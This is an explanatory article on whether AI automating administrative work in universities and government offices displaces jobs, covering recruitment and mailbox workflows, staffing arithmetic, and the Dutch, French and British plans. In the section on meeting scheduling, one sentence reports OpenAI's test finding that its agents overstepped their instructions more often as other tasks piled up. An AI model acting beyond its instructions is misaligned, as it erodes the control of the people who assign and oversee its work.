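# Job displacement when AI automates administrative work in universities and public-sector offices

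## What administrative staff do and how AI takes over parts of it

Universities and government offices employ large numbers of administrative staff to process applications, answer enquiries, handle scheduling, keep records and prepare documents. Since about 2023, these institutions have been giving parts of this work to AI systems, mostly large language models, which read and write ordinary text. Managers, unions and researchers disagree about whether this is already eliminating administrative jobs, whether it will, and whether it should.

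Institutions usually say they adopt these systems because their staff are overloaded. *AI-Enabled Efficiencies and Growth* (2025), from EDUCAUSE, the American association for technology in higher education, presents automation as relief for understaffed teams and a way of "doing less with less". It also acknowledges that some people hear "efficiencies" as code for staff cuts.

### How many people do this work

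British and Australian universities use the term "professional services staff" for employees who neither teach nor do research, from cleaners to directors. Verhamme and Britton (2026), in *The invisible majority*, put their number in the UK at 255,678 full-time equivalents in 2023 (one full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year). They made up 56% of the university workforce and 48% of its pay bill. Administrative and secretarial jobs accounted for 63,895 people in 2023/24, up slightly from four years earlier. The true figure is probably higher, because HEPI, the think tank that published the study, notes that universities in England and Northern Ireland have not had to report all their non-academic staff since 2019/20.

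The UK civil service had 523,185 full-time equivalent staff in June 2026, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*. The closest figure to a count of its clerical workers is the number of officials in the two most junior grades, administrative assistant and administrative officer. The institute's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* puts this at 119,000, down from more than 224,000 in 2010. Grade is only a rough guide to occupation, since many of these officials process benefit claims, tax or passports and would not call themselves office administrators.

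In *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,453,100 of these jobs in the United States in 2024. About 483,000 (14%) were in education, including schools, and about 276,000 (8%) were in government, excluding education and hospitals. These figures leave out general office clerks, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, which the bureau counts as separate occupations.

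### Filling a university vacancy

When a university department wants to hire a timetabling officer, it first needs a job description. A chatbot can draft one in a minute from an old description and a few notes. The manager still has to decide what the job involves and find the money for it. The wording matters because the university uses it to set the pay grade. Most British universities do this with a formal job evaluation system whose structure dates from 1995.

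The advert is a shorter version of the same text, and language models do this kind of rewriting well. Someone in human resources checks the salary, closing date and legal wording before it goes out. In neighbouring offices, more than half of the staff who recruit, market to and admit students already use AI daily or almost daily, according to Martin (2026) in *Half of uni recruiters use AI daily, but tools sit unused*.

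Sifting, the reading and scoring of applications, takes the most time when many people apply. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a trial on applications to an undergraduate research programme, a task similar to sifting job applications. In earlier years, the programme's coordinator recruited and trained a team of graders and reconciled their scores. In the trial, a language model scored every application for passion, clarity of purpose and resilience, and had to cite evidence for each score. The coordinator still drew up the shortlist, but finished in a fraction of the usual time. The results are preliminary, and the model's reliability varied with its version and with the quality of the application. Employers would have a further reason for caution, because rejected candidates can sue for discrimination.

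Staff then have to find an hour when the whole panel and each candidate are free. This task suits an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps by itself using tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Ordinary office software could not yet fully do this in August 2026. Microsoft listed scheduling and updating meetings among the things its Copilot assistant could not do from a shared or delegated mailbox, the kind a recruitment team uses. More capable agents arrived that autumn. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) describes agents that run on their own cloud computers and keep working on an assignment while the user is away. Such an agent could follow up with a candidate who has not replied. OpenAI found in testing that the agents overstepped their instructions more often as other tasks piled up in between,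 so a named person has to supervise them.

Before making a firm offer, the university checks a candidate's references, qualifications and right to work. Software can read a scanned passport or degree certificate and flag a date that does not match. The university is liable for mistakes in these checks, so a member of staff normally looks at the documents and signs.

The last step is preparing the contract and the payroll record, which mostly means copying details from one form to another. *Email as the Interface to Generative AI Models* (2025) proposes a system in which an administrator emails the details with scanned documents attached, and the software reads the scans and sends back the completed form. A person then checks the salary and start date, because a mistake in either would affect someone's pay. Many institutions are far from this level of automation. One employee of a large university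 told Verhamme and Britton that it still ran all its hiring on Word documents. An ordinary human resources database would remove much of that retyping without any AI.

### Running a shared enquiries mailbox

The second process, answering email, is continuous. Students, applicants or members of the public write to one address, and a team sorts the emails, looks up the answers, drafts replies, approves them, sends them and keeps a record.

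The best documented example of sorting comes from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), whose correspondence mailbox has received about 30,540 emails a month since March 2024. According to FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, a set of AI models summarises each email, identifies the relevant minister and subject, and matches it with a drafting team. Employees used to do nearly all of this by hand. The models vary considerably in accuracy. The one that detects when a colleague's email asks for a particular type of case to be opened was right about 95% of the time in testing. The one that chooses how to handle an email (forward it to another department, send a standard reply, or log it as a case) is right about 60% of the time, up from 34% for the model it replaced. At that error rate, a person has to check every email after the software has processed it, and the FCDO requires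 this check.

Cumberland Council's *Show and Tell* describes a simpler arrangement that the English council was still testing. The AI scores how well an email fits each category, and the service team writes the categories and the rules for where each kind of email goes. This gives the team control but also the new task of keeping the lists up to date.

AI tools now tend to combine looking up information and drafting a reply into a single step. The UK's Department for Education (DfE) has piloted a tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a set of approved documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes a reply from them. If the briefing packs do not cover the question, the tool is meant to reply that the information is not available. In *Correspondence Drafter*, the department forecast, before user testing, that drafting time would fall from about 30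 minutes to one. For universities, *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes much the same design, with additional training on admissions questions, and again has staff review and edit each draft.

People still approve what the AI drafts. A DfE official reads the draft, edits or rewrites it, pastes it into a new email, and checks it again along with the address. Governments elsewhere have adopted similar rules for more serious matters. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025) commits the department to human oversight of any AI decision that affects people or organisations.

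Staff at both British departments send emails themselves, which takes only a second. Limits in office software partly require this. Microsoft says Copilot can flag, move, archive and delete messages on command in an employee's own inbox, but in August 2026 it could not yet sort or send email from a shared one.

The last step is record-keeping. At the FCDO, software enters case details into the case management system, and staff check them. Years later, specialists have to decide which emails to keep, which are sensitive and which the government may release. Data in government's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026) describes specialists working one message at a time through mailboxes, some of which hold hundreds of thousands of items.

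### From tasks to posts

In these two processes, AI takes over tasks rather than posts. A post is a funded position on an institution's staff list, whether or not someone fills it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists eight typical duties for a secretary, including answering the telephone, arranging meetings, editing documents and basic bookkeeping. If software takes over the editing, the institution still needs someone for the other seven duties.

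Saving staff time allows a post to be cut only if a manager can combine the hours that different people save. If eight administrators in one office each save an eighth of their week, seven of them could in principle do the work of eight. But if they work in eight separate departments, each gains about half a day a week and the number of posts stays the same.

Posts can go in several ways:

- Dismissal: the employer abolishes the post and makes its holder redundant. One university employee told Verhamme and Britton of discovering, while on secondment and after 19 years' service, that the new staffing structure no longer contained the post. Voluntary exit schemes, which pay people to leave, are a gentler version.
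- Attrition: someone retires or resigns and the employer does not replace them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 358,300 openings a year for secretaries and administrative assistants from 2024 to 2034, mostly to replace leavers. That is roughly a tenth of the occupation every year, enough for an employer to shrink an office quickly without dismissing anyone.
- A hiring freeze: the employer stops recruiting, whichever posts happen to fall vacant. The number of people joining the UK civil service fell by over 30% in the year to March 2025, and the Institute for Government thinks freezes are the likely cause.
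- Merger: the employer pools several small offices into one central team with fewer posts than the offices had between them.
- Regrading: a junior post becomes a more senior one, often with different duties. The two most junior grades made up 37.9% of the civil service in 2016 and 24.5% in 2026, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*. Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government argued in a 2025 blog post that automation could explain part of the shift but that grade inflation, the practice of promoting people to make up for poor pay, was the major cause.
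- Outsourcing: a contractor or a subsidiary company takes over the work. Several British universities have set up subsidiaries that hire new professional services staff on different terms, particularly for pensions.

Displacement means the loss of a job, or of an opening that would otherwise have existed, because a machine does the work. An unfilled vacancy can therefore be displacement even if nobody is sacked, and the person who loses out is a job-seeker who never hears about the job. Outsourcing and regrading can also remove administrators from a staff list, with no machine involved. Institutions can also cut a post but keep its holder through redeployment, which means moving them to another job with the same employer. A count of administrative posts is therefore little use for measuring displacement without information on how the posts were lost.

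### The arithmetic of staffing

For work that comes in cases, such as applications or emails, the number of posts an office needs follows from a simple identity:

N = V × t / H

N is the number of posts needed, V the number of cases a year, t the staff hours each case takes, and H the hours one post supplies in a year after holidays, sickness and training.

The DfE, for example, receives about 1,000 queries a month that need a reply, so V is 12,000. Each reply takes about half an hour to draft, so t is 0.5. Assuming H is 1,500, which is reasonable for an office job, the department needs 12,000 × 0.5 / 1,500 = 4 posts to draft replies.

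The department expects its tool to cover 80% of queries. If those took one minute each and the rest still took 30, the yearly total would fall from 6,000 hours to 1,360, and N, the number of posts needed, would fall from 4 to 0.9. But an official has to read each draft, correct it and check it again before sending. If that takes ten minutes per query, the total is 2,800 hours, or 1.9 posts. The extra nine minutes per query add about one post, which is why so much of the argument about AI in offices concerns how long checking takes.

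V can also change. At the second of those speeds, where the average query takes 14 minutes, the department would need four posts again if queries slightly more than doubled, to about 25,700 a year. That could happen if people write in more often because replies come quickly or because chatbots can write their letters for them.

The identity gives the number of posts the work requires, but an institution may fund fewer. If the DfE funded three drafting posts instead of four, its staff would answer 9,000 queries a year at the old speed and leave 3,000 waiting. Staff in an office like that would first use an AI tool to clear the backlog, and the tool might not remove any posts.

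The dispute over AI and administrative jobs is largely about these quantities. People who expect large reductions think t will fall a long way, even including time spent checking, V will stay roughly the same, and managers will give up the posts they no longer need. Those who expect jobs to change but survive think checking will use up much of the time saved, V will rise, or staff will spend the time on work they had been neglecting. A third group holds that finance directors and treasuries first set the number of funded posts, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that t and the length of the queue then have to adjust.

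The identity uses yearly averages, but offices often staff for peaks, such as the week when exam results come out or the days after an embassy closes. This complicates all three positions. The FCDO chose its triage tool partly because it could absorb a sudden surge in email at no additional cost. Where AI can handle the peaks, an office may be able to spare more people than the yearly average suggests.

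### Why these offices do not behave like firms

A private company that cuts the cost of serving a customer can lower its prices, win more customers and perhaps end up hiring. A ministry that answers letters more cheaply earns nothing from answering more of them, because most of its services have no price and someone else sets its budget. The British government now gives departments savings targets for their administrative budgets and has avoided a target for staff numbers, an approach the Institute for Government calls "pounds not people". A department may therefore have to make the savings before it knows whether any software will deliver them.

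Universities are somewhere in between. They charge fees, but government regulates much of that income, and Verhamme and Britton argue that universities therefore cannot raise prices to escape a deficit and look to staffing for savings instead. A finance director under that pressure needs cashable savings, which lower actual spending. An hour freed in an administrator's week becomes a cashable saving only when the university stops paying for something as a result.

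A public office also cannot turn work away as a firm can drop an unprofitable customer. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, for example, public authorities, including most universities, must normally answer a request for information within 20 working days, regardless of staffing or the number of requests.

Removing staff is also slower. A British employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment must consult with a view to reaching agreement. The rule also applies to private firms, but unions are far stronger in the public sector and take up the matter early. The DfE's drafting tool was still a pilot when the Public and Commercial Services Union urged the government to protect employees' jobs, according to Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*. Unions can resist dismissals more than any other way of cutting posts. Leaving a vacancy unfilled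 is the easiest way for these institutions to lose a post, because it needs no redundancy payment and usually no consultation.

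## The case that AI will and should reduce administrative posts

People who want AI to reduce administrative staff base their argument on cost. Staff are the largest expense of a university or ministry, and much clerical work consists of producing and moving text, which software now does cheaply. Salaries for this work use money that could go to teaching or public services. They conclude that an institution that keeps the posts anyway is putting its employees ahead of the people it exists to serve.

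### Bagshaw's argument for universities

Ant Bagshaw, deputy chief executive of the Australian Public Policy Institute, argues that AI will and should reduce administrative posts in an essay for a collection from HEPI and the University of Southampton. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Painful job losses likely’ as AI fills university admin roles* (2025), he believes that staff cuts are the "only place that real and sustained savings can be made". He considers reports, agendas, policies and minutes ready to be automated. AI has also made it possible to automate more specialist work, such as interpreting a university's statutes and regulations. Bagshaw does not expect professional services staff to disappear, since some jobs need a physical presence and others benefit from human contact, but he thinks "the net result is likely fewer jobs".

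He argues that universities should accept this because they exist to provide useful education and research rather than to look after the welfare of staff. Countries that want to keep sending a large share of their population to university need higher productivity to afford it. He adds that the growth in student numbers has already made universities less personal for students and staff.

Bagshaw concedes that generative AI is prone to bias, error and invention. He replies that the present system is flawed too, and that if universities must choose between the two, "we should choose the cheaper one". This is the weakest step in his argument, because it works only if the two systems' mistakes are similar in number and seriousness. If a chatbot gives an applicant the wrong deadline, the harm falls on the applicant and never appears in the university's accounts. The cost of the AI system also has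 to include the pay of the staff who check its work.

Bagshaw wants universities to start retraining affected staff now, which he calls more humane than sustaining "jobs which machines can do better and cheaper". Starting early would help because a university could move people into vacancies as they arise over several years. If it waited for a deficit, it might have to dismiss them. But retraining does not create posts, so if he is right that there will be fewer jobs overall, some of the people who retrain will have to leave the sector.

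### Administrative bloat

In the United States, critics were making a similar argument before AI chatbots became common. They complain of "administrative bloat", meaning that universities have for decades added employees who do not teach. AI weakens the usual defence that these employees are needed to do the paperwork.

Louisiana State University acted on this view in the summer of 2026. Its new president, Wade Rousse, announced that it would lay off 25 administrators and spend the savings on research and hiring academics (Marcus, 2026, *Colleges are cutting administrative jobs*). Saying how the savings will be spent makes the case for cuts much stronger, because the public can see what it gets in exchange for the posts. The University of Utah plans a larger cut, eliminating as many as 855 non-teaching positions within a year. Across a large sample of US institutions, the non-teaching workforce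 shrank in 2025.

However, these cuts are weak evidence about clerical work. Louisiana State laid off its head of finance, the vice president in charge of discrimination complaints, and 16 marketing and communications employees who wrote copy, made videos or took photographs. Rousse spoke of streamlining operations, but none of those jobs is mainly form-filling. The "bloat" figures include everyone who does not teach, so they could rise just as easily because universities hired counsellors or fundraisers as because they hired clerks. Verhamme and Britton's figures show that the number of administrative and secretarial staff in UK universities barely rose in the four years to 2023/24. A university with too many managers may well still need more staff to answer admissions emails.

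### The Dutch plan

The most ambitious attempt to put the argument into practice is in the Netherlands. On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible for what the cabinet calls "decisive government", sent parliament a progress letter. In its opening, available through 1848.nl's *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), he promises a simpler, smarter and smaller government, with a multi-year plan to follow within six months.

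The Dutch central government had about 160,000 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2025, a record and 41% more than in 2018. The cabinet wants to remove about 25,000 of these posts, or 16%, by 2035. The savings should reach €900 million in 2027 and rise to €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI* (Stan, 2026).

The cut comes to about 2,800 posts a year over nine years, or 1.7% of the present total each year. Attrition alone could probably achieve that if the vacancies arose in the right places. But the cuts will be uneven. Police and defence are among the exempt areas, so ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy must cut more, and some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff. Opposition members of parliament have asked whether a newspaper was right that the education ministry's staffing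 budget will fall by 30% (Moorman, Abdi and colleagues, 2026, *De Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid*). The tax office and the UWV, the employee benefits agency, are unlikely to be spared, although both are already under strain (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*).

Van der Burg gives two reasons besides saving money for wanting a smaller civil service. In an interview with Van Trigt (2026), *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, he said that the state is other organisations' biggest competitor for workers, and that public support for government is falling and would recover if government delivered. The first reason applies even without a budget deficit, because in a country short of workers, someone in an unnecessary clerical post could be working somewhere else. Earlier in 2026 the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it wanted to free scarce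 labour for the sectors with the worst shortages. How well this works depends on whether people move into those sectors, and a school-leaver who would otherwise have become a clerk is more likely to become a nurse than someone already working as a benefits clerk.

The cabinet also disputes that fewer staff must mean worse service. In a paper to the Tweede Kamer (2026), it agreed with researchers that extra spending and staff do not by themselves guarantee better service. It also cited the Netherlands Court of Audit, which reviewed studies of a selection of government agencies and found no clear link, positive or negative, between quality and productivity. That finding is a fair answer to the claim that efficiency always harms quality, but it is much weaker support for halving the staff of a particular department, which is a far bigger change than ordinary differences in productivity. In *Een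 overheid die doet wat nodig is* (2025), Silvio Erkens of the VVD, Van der Burg's party, names Estonia, Singapore and Norway as proof that a government can be smaller, more modern and more efficient.

### How much of the plan depends on AI

Headlines presented the Dutch cuts as an AI programme, but AI is one of several means, and so far the least specified.

| Means | Main measures | Figure or date |
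|---|---|---|
| Simpler rules | Fewer rules and fewer exceptions in new laws; fewer advisory bodies and policy evaluations | 750 rules scrapped or simplified by the end of 2027; an extra €200 million a year in savings, starting in 2028 |
| Shared systems and buildings | Standard IT, joint purchasing, one desk for every two employees, sale of surplus buildings | Details due in the spring budget update |
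| AI | Chatbots for enquiries, automation of administrative tasks, AI in purchasing | Goals and savings plans due in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Doing less | Dropping some government tasks altogether | Choices still to come |

Nieuws.nl's *Ministeries schrappen en versimpelen 750 regels voor 2027* (2026) gives the figure of 750 rules and reports that each ministry has its own target. The €200 million was in the September budget, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil extra bezuinigen door regels te versimpelen* (2026).

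*Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* (Monterie, 2026) describes the cabinet's plans to use chatbots on a large scale to take over administrative tasks and answer the public around the clock, with the explicit aim of needing far fewer officials in both policy and service delivery. Yet Van der Burg warned that AI is no miracle cure. He said earlier digital projects often led to more staff, additional tasks and rising spending on outside IT workers. Joint purchasing reduces the need for support staff without any AI, because it eliminates internal billing between departments and the related checks.

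In an interview reported by Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026), Van der Burg himself said he expects the largest gain from simpler policy with fewer exceptions. The only figure for AI savings in circulation before the letter came from unnamed sources. *Dutch cabinet wants AI to help slash civil service* (Gore-Langton, 2026) relays a newspaper report that AI could save hundreds of millions of euros. Even €900 million would be about a quarter of the €3.5 billion.

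Simplifying rules may well reduce staffing needs more than AI does, as the staffing identity N = V × t / H shows. AI reduces t, the hours each case takes, but staff spend some of the saved time checking its output. Abolishing an exception to a benefit rule also reduces t, because staff no longer have to establish whether the exception applies, and it creates no AI output to check. Abolishing a permit reduces V, the number of cases, to zero. A lecturer commenting on Bagshaw's argument made the same point, saying that if course documents really matter so little, universities should stop writing them instead of having AI do it.

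The total saving of €3.5 billion probably includes buildings, purchasing and contractors as well as wages. Divided by 25,000 posts, it comes to €140,000 a year for each post, well above an ordinary official's salary.

Parliament has passed non-binding motions calling on the cabinet to raise government productivity by 20% through AI. If each employee did 20% more and the workload stayed the same, about 133,000 people (160,000 / 1.2) could do the work of 160,000. That is 27,000 fewer, close to the cabinet's cut of 25,000. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that AI would have to raise productivity by nearly 20% to achieve the cut if the other measures failed.

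### Estimates of what AI could replace

For some time the best-known number in this debate came from the Tony Blair Institute, set up by the former British prime minister. In July 2024 it estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Its researchers took task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to assess which tasks AI could help with and how much time it would save.

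The institute drew criticism for using AI in its analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The analysis relied on GPT-4's judgement of what AI could do, and nobody had timed civil servants doing the work with and without the software. The database also describes American jobs. Models have improved greatly since then, so GPT-4's judgement may understate what AI can do. The estimate of time saved has a different weakness, because savings depend on checking, old computer systems and office habits, which better models do not automatically change.

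Even if the estimate is right, saving a fifth of staff time could remove at most a fifth of posts, and only where managers can combine the saved hours. The institute treated the pace as a political choice, "within the government's gift to determine". Blair has since gone further than Bagshaw, calling in the summer of 2026 for "not civil-service retraining, but a new cadre of workforce".

A 2025 Dutch report gives much larger numbers. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2025) cited its conclusion that generative AI could save up to €20 billion and free up work equivalent to 255,000 to 465,000 full-time jobs. Central government employs only about 160,000 people, so the estimate must cover far more of the public sector than the ministries. The members compared it with 425,000 vacancies, but the minister's reply, reproduced on berthub.eu, corrected this figure to a forecast for 2033. If that shortage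 does appear, AI could do the work of several hundred thousand people without displacing anyone, because the posts would otherwise be empty. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that AI can do the work than that staff numbers will fall.

Results from actual use are more modest. In a ten-month French government trial, an AI assistant reduced the time spent on writing tasks by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%. Officials spend only part of their week on these tasks, so the overall saving is smaller. Finance ministries also remain reluctant to count on savings from AI. When the British Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings in October 2026, it mentioned AI in several places but gave no figure for its contribution.

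### Whether the posts would stay cut

Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, doubts that the cabinet will meet its target. In comments carried by The Straits Times, she noted that hiring picked up again after previous civil service cuts, and that AI can also create work, for instance when people use it to file complaints.

The Dutch record supports her. Every cabinet since Ruud Lubbers's took office in 1982 has wanted to cut the civil service, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). One cabinet paper in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government gazette, forecast a cut of 8 to 12% from about 150,000 posts, including those at independent agencies, based on 2012 staffing figures. By a narrower count, central government then grew from 110,000 full-time posts in 2017 to 160,000. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante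 overheid* quotes the newspaper de Volkskrant's explanation that ministries find it hard to cut themselves and parliament more often asks ministers to do more than to do less.

The best reply is that several of those cabinets controlled spending rather than the number of posts. In a 2025 answer published on 1848.nl, the government acknowledged that the previous cabinet did not use full-time equivalents to steer its cuts. That October, the government told the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house, that whether staff numbers fell overall would depend on new tasks and on how many contractors became civil servants. An older programme had reportedly met its numerical target, and in a debate recorded by Officiële bekendmakingen, a Labour member of parliament asked whether this was because the cabinet at the time had capped posts. If so, reductions can hold when a government limits posts directly.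 The VVD's Arend Kisteman made this argument in November 2026 when asked why he now had confidence in such a plan, pointing to its "rock-hard target", according to Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026).

André Flach, of the small Christian party SGP, answered that setting a number achieves nothing. He has a point, because a target for 2035 doesn't bind anyone today the way a yearly cap on posts does. But a ministry can meet a cap by hiring contractors. The cabinet wants to reduce outside hiring too, but partly by bringing specialist knowledge in-house, which adds civil servants.

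AI could make job cuts more likely to last than they were in the past. When earlier cabinets removed officials, the letters and applications kept coming, and managers eventually had to hire again. If software takes over that work, managers will face less pressure to rehire, but the software has to be working before the staff leave. Van der Burg agrees that government must invest first and save afterwards. Tom Lash, who covers government for the news site De Correspondent, told NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* that the cabinet is instead taking the money away first and then looking for efficiencies. The timetable supports him for at least the first year, since the cabinet expects to save €900 million in 2027 but will only set its goals for AI in the first three months of that year.

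## The case that AI frees time and changes jobs without removing them

The Dutch cabinet wants to stop paying for the hours that AI saves. Other governments, and many university leaders, say they would rather keep the staff and use those hours better. They reason that an administrative job consists of many tasks and that AI will take over only some of them. Staff can then spend the time on backlogs, difficult cases and personal contact, which understaffed offices have been neglecting.

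### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists such as David Autor describe an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to French public servants in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a study for three government inspectorates. They used scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, which had AI rate 30,000 tasks from 0 (cannot be automated) to 1 (software needs no human help). The scores are used to measure each occupation's AI exposure, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up.

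The ILO also looks at how much the scores vary within an occupation, and the bundle argument depends on that variation. A receptionist who books rooms and calms angry visitors will still have visitors to calm when software does the booking, but a clerk who copies data from forms all day has few other tasks.

By this measure, one in five French public officials, or 1.13 million people, work in exposed occupations. More than 700,000 of them are in the top two of the ILO's four tiers. Office clerks, payroll staff, secretaries and receptionists are among the largest exposed groups, while most work done by teachers, police officers and care assistants is relatively unexposed. Exposure does not predict job loss, but the bundle argument is weaker for clerical staff than for most other public employees. Its defenders can reply that task lists leave out much of what experienced administrators do,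 such as knowing which professors to phone because they don't read email.

The inspectorates' best evidence concerns work that offices were failing to do. Municipal services in Plaisir, a town west of Paris, used to miss 55% of telephone calls, and with a chatbot they miss 8%. Nobody used to answer those extra 47 calls in every 100, so software that takes them removes no one's work. At Services publics +, a French programme that collects feedback on public services, staff using an AI search tool cut the average reply time from 19 days to three.

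AI also creates tasks, especially checking its output. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), from the French government's digital directorate, holds officials responsible for whatever they send and warns them never to let AI email the public unsupervised. It also advises them not to give AI a task they could not do themselves, so an office that follows the guide has to keep people who know the work. Danish researchers have also found that chatbots create new tasks and reorganise work.

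But a job checking AI's work is less secure than a job doing work AI cannot do at all. Britain's Foreign Office has staff check every email because its sorting software still makes many mistakes. If the software were right 99% of the time, a manager might decide that checking one email in twenty was enough.

### What governments and universities have promised

France has made the clearest commitment. In the foreword to DINUM's guide, David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, writes that "our AI will not replace public servants" and that it must first give them back time. He adds that nobody chose public service to type up minutes or copy out tables. The Straits Times reports that the government also rejects any AI that dehumanises relations between citizens and the administration.

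In June 2026 the government launched an AI assistant for about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *L'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026). The modest time savings already mentioned came from the preceding trial, which involved 10,000 licences. The official evaluation, DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), dates the trial from December 2025 to June 2026, which is shorter than the ten months reported in the press.

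Amiel's promise is a statement of policy, and the guide has no legal force. An agreement with the public-sector unions could carry more weight. *Le projet d'accord-cadre entend garantir une IA au service de l'humain* (Banque des Territoires, 2026) reports that the draft puts "people at the centre" and sets up continuing national and local talks on AI. But Grolier (2026), writing for the union Force ouvrière (FO) in *Intelligence artificielle dans la Fonction publique*, objects that nothing in the draft stops employers from using productivity gains to justify cutting posts. Another union, the CGT, wants employers to study which tasks each AI system will remove, create or move, and how that will affect jobs, before they introduce it (CGT Services publics, *Projet d'accord-cadre*, 2026). The agreement was still pending at the end of November, with four unions supporting it and FO waiting for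 a response to its final demands (Lesueur, *Quel que soit le sujet, le gouvernement peine à finaliser des accords*, 2026).

The British government has been vaguer. In PoliticsHome's *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training* (2025), a government spokesperson says it wants to "free civil servants from routine administrative tasks" so that they can concentrate on delivering for the public. That goal leaves open how many civil servants there will be.

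EDUCAUSE expects automation to give university staff time for professional development and for tasks they rarely get to. Its example is the University of British Columbia, where changes in enrolment have strained the budget. Jennifer Burns, who runs the university's IT department of more than 550 people, helped design a year-long course in AI skills, and about 230 staff have enrolled in the first part. She describes the aim as "augmenting their work, not replacing them", and accepts that some may use the qualification to get a job elsewhere. IT staff probably have better prospects elsewhere than admissions clerks do, so the example is weak evidence of what happens to clerical staff.

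### Automating work that nobody applies to do

The argument is most persuasive where posts are already vacant. EDUCAUSE says universities would struggle to attract and keep staff even if their budgets recovered, especially in regions with demographic, geographic or economic disadvantages. If a rural college has advertised three times for an admissions officer without success, software that answers applicants' questions does not displace anyone. AI may also make posts easier to keep filled. Cunéo and colleagues report that it has helped reduce staff turnover at an administrative centre in Haute-Savoie, in the French Alps.

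Employers can misuse this argument, because a vacancy looks the same on a staff list whether nobody applied or the finance director froze recruitment. To tell which happened, one would need to know how often the institution advertised, what it offered to pay and how many people applied. The shortage also has to be in the jobs being automated. EDUCAUSE bases its account of understaffing on reports from technology professionals, and a university that cannot find a database engineer may still get dozens of applications for a job at the enquiries desk. If software does the work during a shortage, the institution may not reopen the post once people are applying again.

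### What British civil servants hope for and fear

In *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, Otto and Donaghy (2026) surveyed the views of 2,067 members of the FDA, the British union for managers and professionals in public service, in August and September 2025. They also held three focus groups of 30 civil servants. The Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated with the Labour Party, published the study. The FDA supported it but did not control its content.

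Otto and Donaghy recruited survey respondents from the union's membership and give no response rate, so people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. At least 1,141 respondents (55%) were at Grade 7 or above, well up the civil service hierarchy, and the published breakdown has no entry for administrative assistants or administrative officers. The survey is therefore better evidence about the people who would manage the freed time than about clerks.

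These officials were more hopeful about public services than about their own work. Sixty-two percent expected AI to improve how their department serves the public, and 17% disagreed. Only 46% expected it to make their jobs more satisfying, and 26% disagreed. Forty-one percent wanted their department to adopt AI faster, and 34% disagreed.

Almost half of respondents (49%) were at least moderately concerned about their department's use of AI. Of the 1,087 who explained their concerns, about 300 described possible harm to the workforce. Some feared losing their jobs, and others thought junior colleagues would lose the chance to build skills. Only 3% described something that had already gone wrong. One respondent had helped automate a process that previously needed more than 100 staff, which fits Bagshaw's view better than the view that AI changes jobs without removing them.

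Otto and Donaghy recommend that the government invest in automation and support its staff first, accept higher costs for a while, and cut costs only when the new systems are stable. Productivity usually falls while an organisation changes how it works, so an office that loses staff then may have too few people to run the service and make the new system work. They also want departments to keep a capped share of the measured gains and spend it on their workforce. Unions should help decide how departments use AI, since only 29% of respondents said their employer had consulted them about it and 66% wanted more involvement.

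Otto and Donaghy also call for retraining people in roles "at risk of displacement", so they do not promise that every post will survive. They mainly object to cutting posts before the automation works.

### Where the argument can fail

When AI frees staff time, jobs are safe only while there is other useful work to do. Suppose an office of ten people has a backlog. At the 1,500 hours per post assumed earlier, they work 15,000 hours a year, and AI frees a fifth of that, or 3,000 hours. A backlog that takes 6,000 hours to clear will fill the freed time for two years. After that, the office has two more posts than it needs unless staff have found longer-lasting work. Advising students or helping people with complicated benefit claims could fill the time for much longer, because new people need help every year. There is less room to use the time on faster replies. At Services publics +, for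 example, the average wait can fall by only three more days.

Managers also have to be able to decide how the freed time is used. Cunéo and colleagues found that AI currently saves French officials time in scattered amounts, which administrations rarely measure. Spare minutes are hard to combine, whether to give a student an extra appointment or to cut a post, so staff may mainly get a slightly less hurried day.

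Even if plenty of work is waiting, staff can take it on only if whoever controls the budget keeps paying for their time. Otto and Donaghy note that the British chancellor has committed to cutting public-sector running costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and had earlier suggested that savings could reduce headcount by 10,000. The government cannot save an hour's pay and also have someone spend that hour helping the public. Suppose a department's staffing budget falls by 15% while AI reduces the hours its existing work requires by 10%. For every 100 hours it used to pay for, it now needs 90 but can pay for only 85. The service gets worse even though the software works as planned, and nobody has time for the harder cases.

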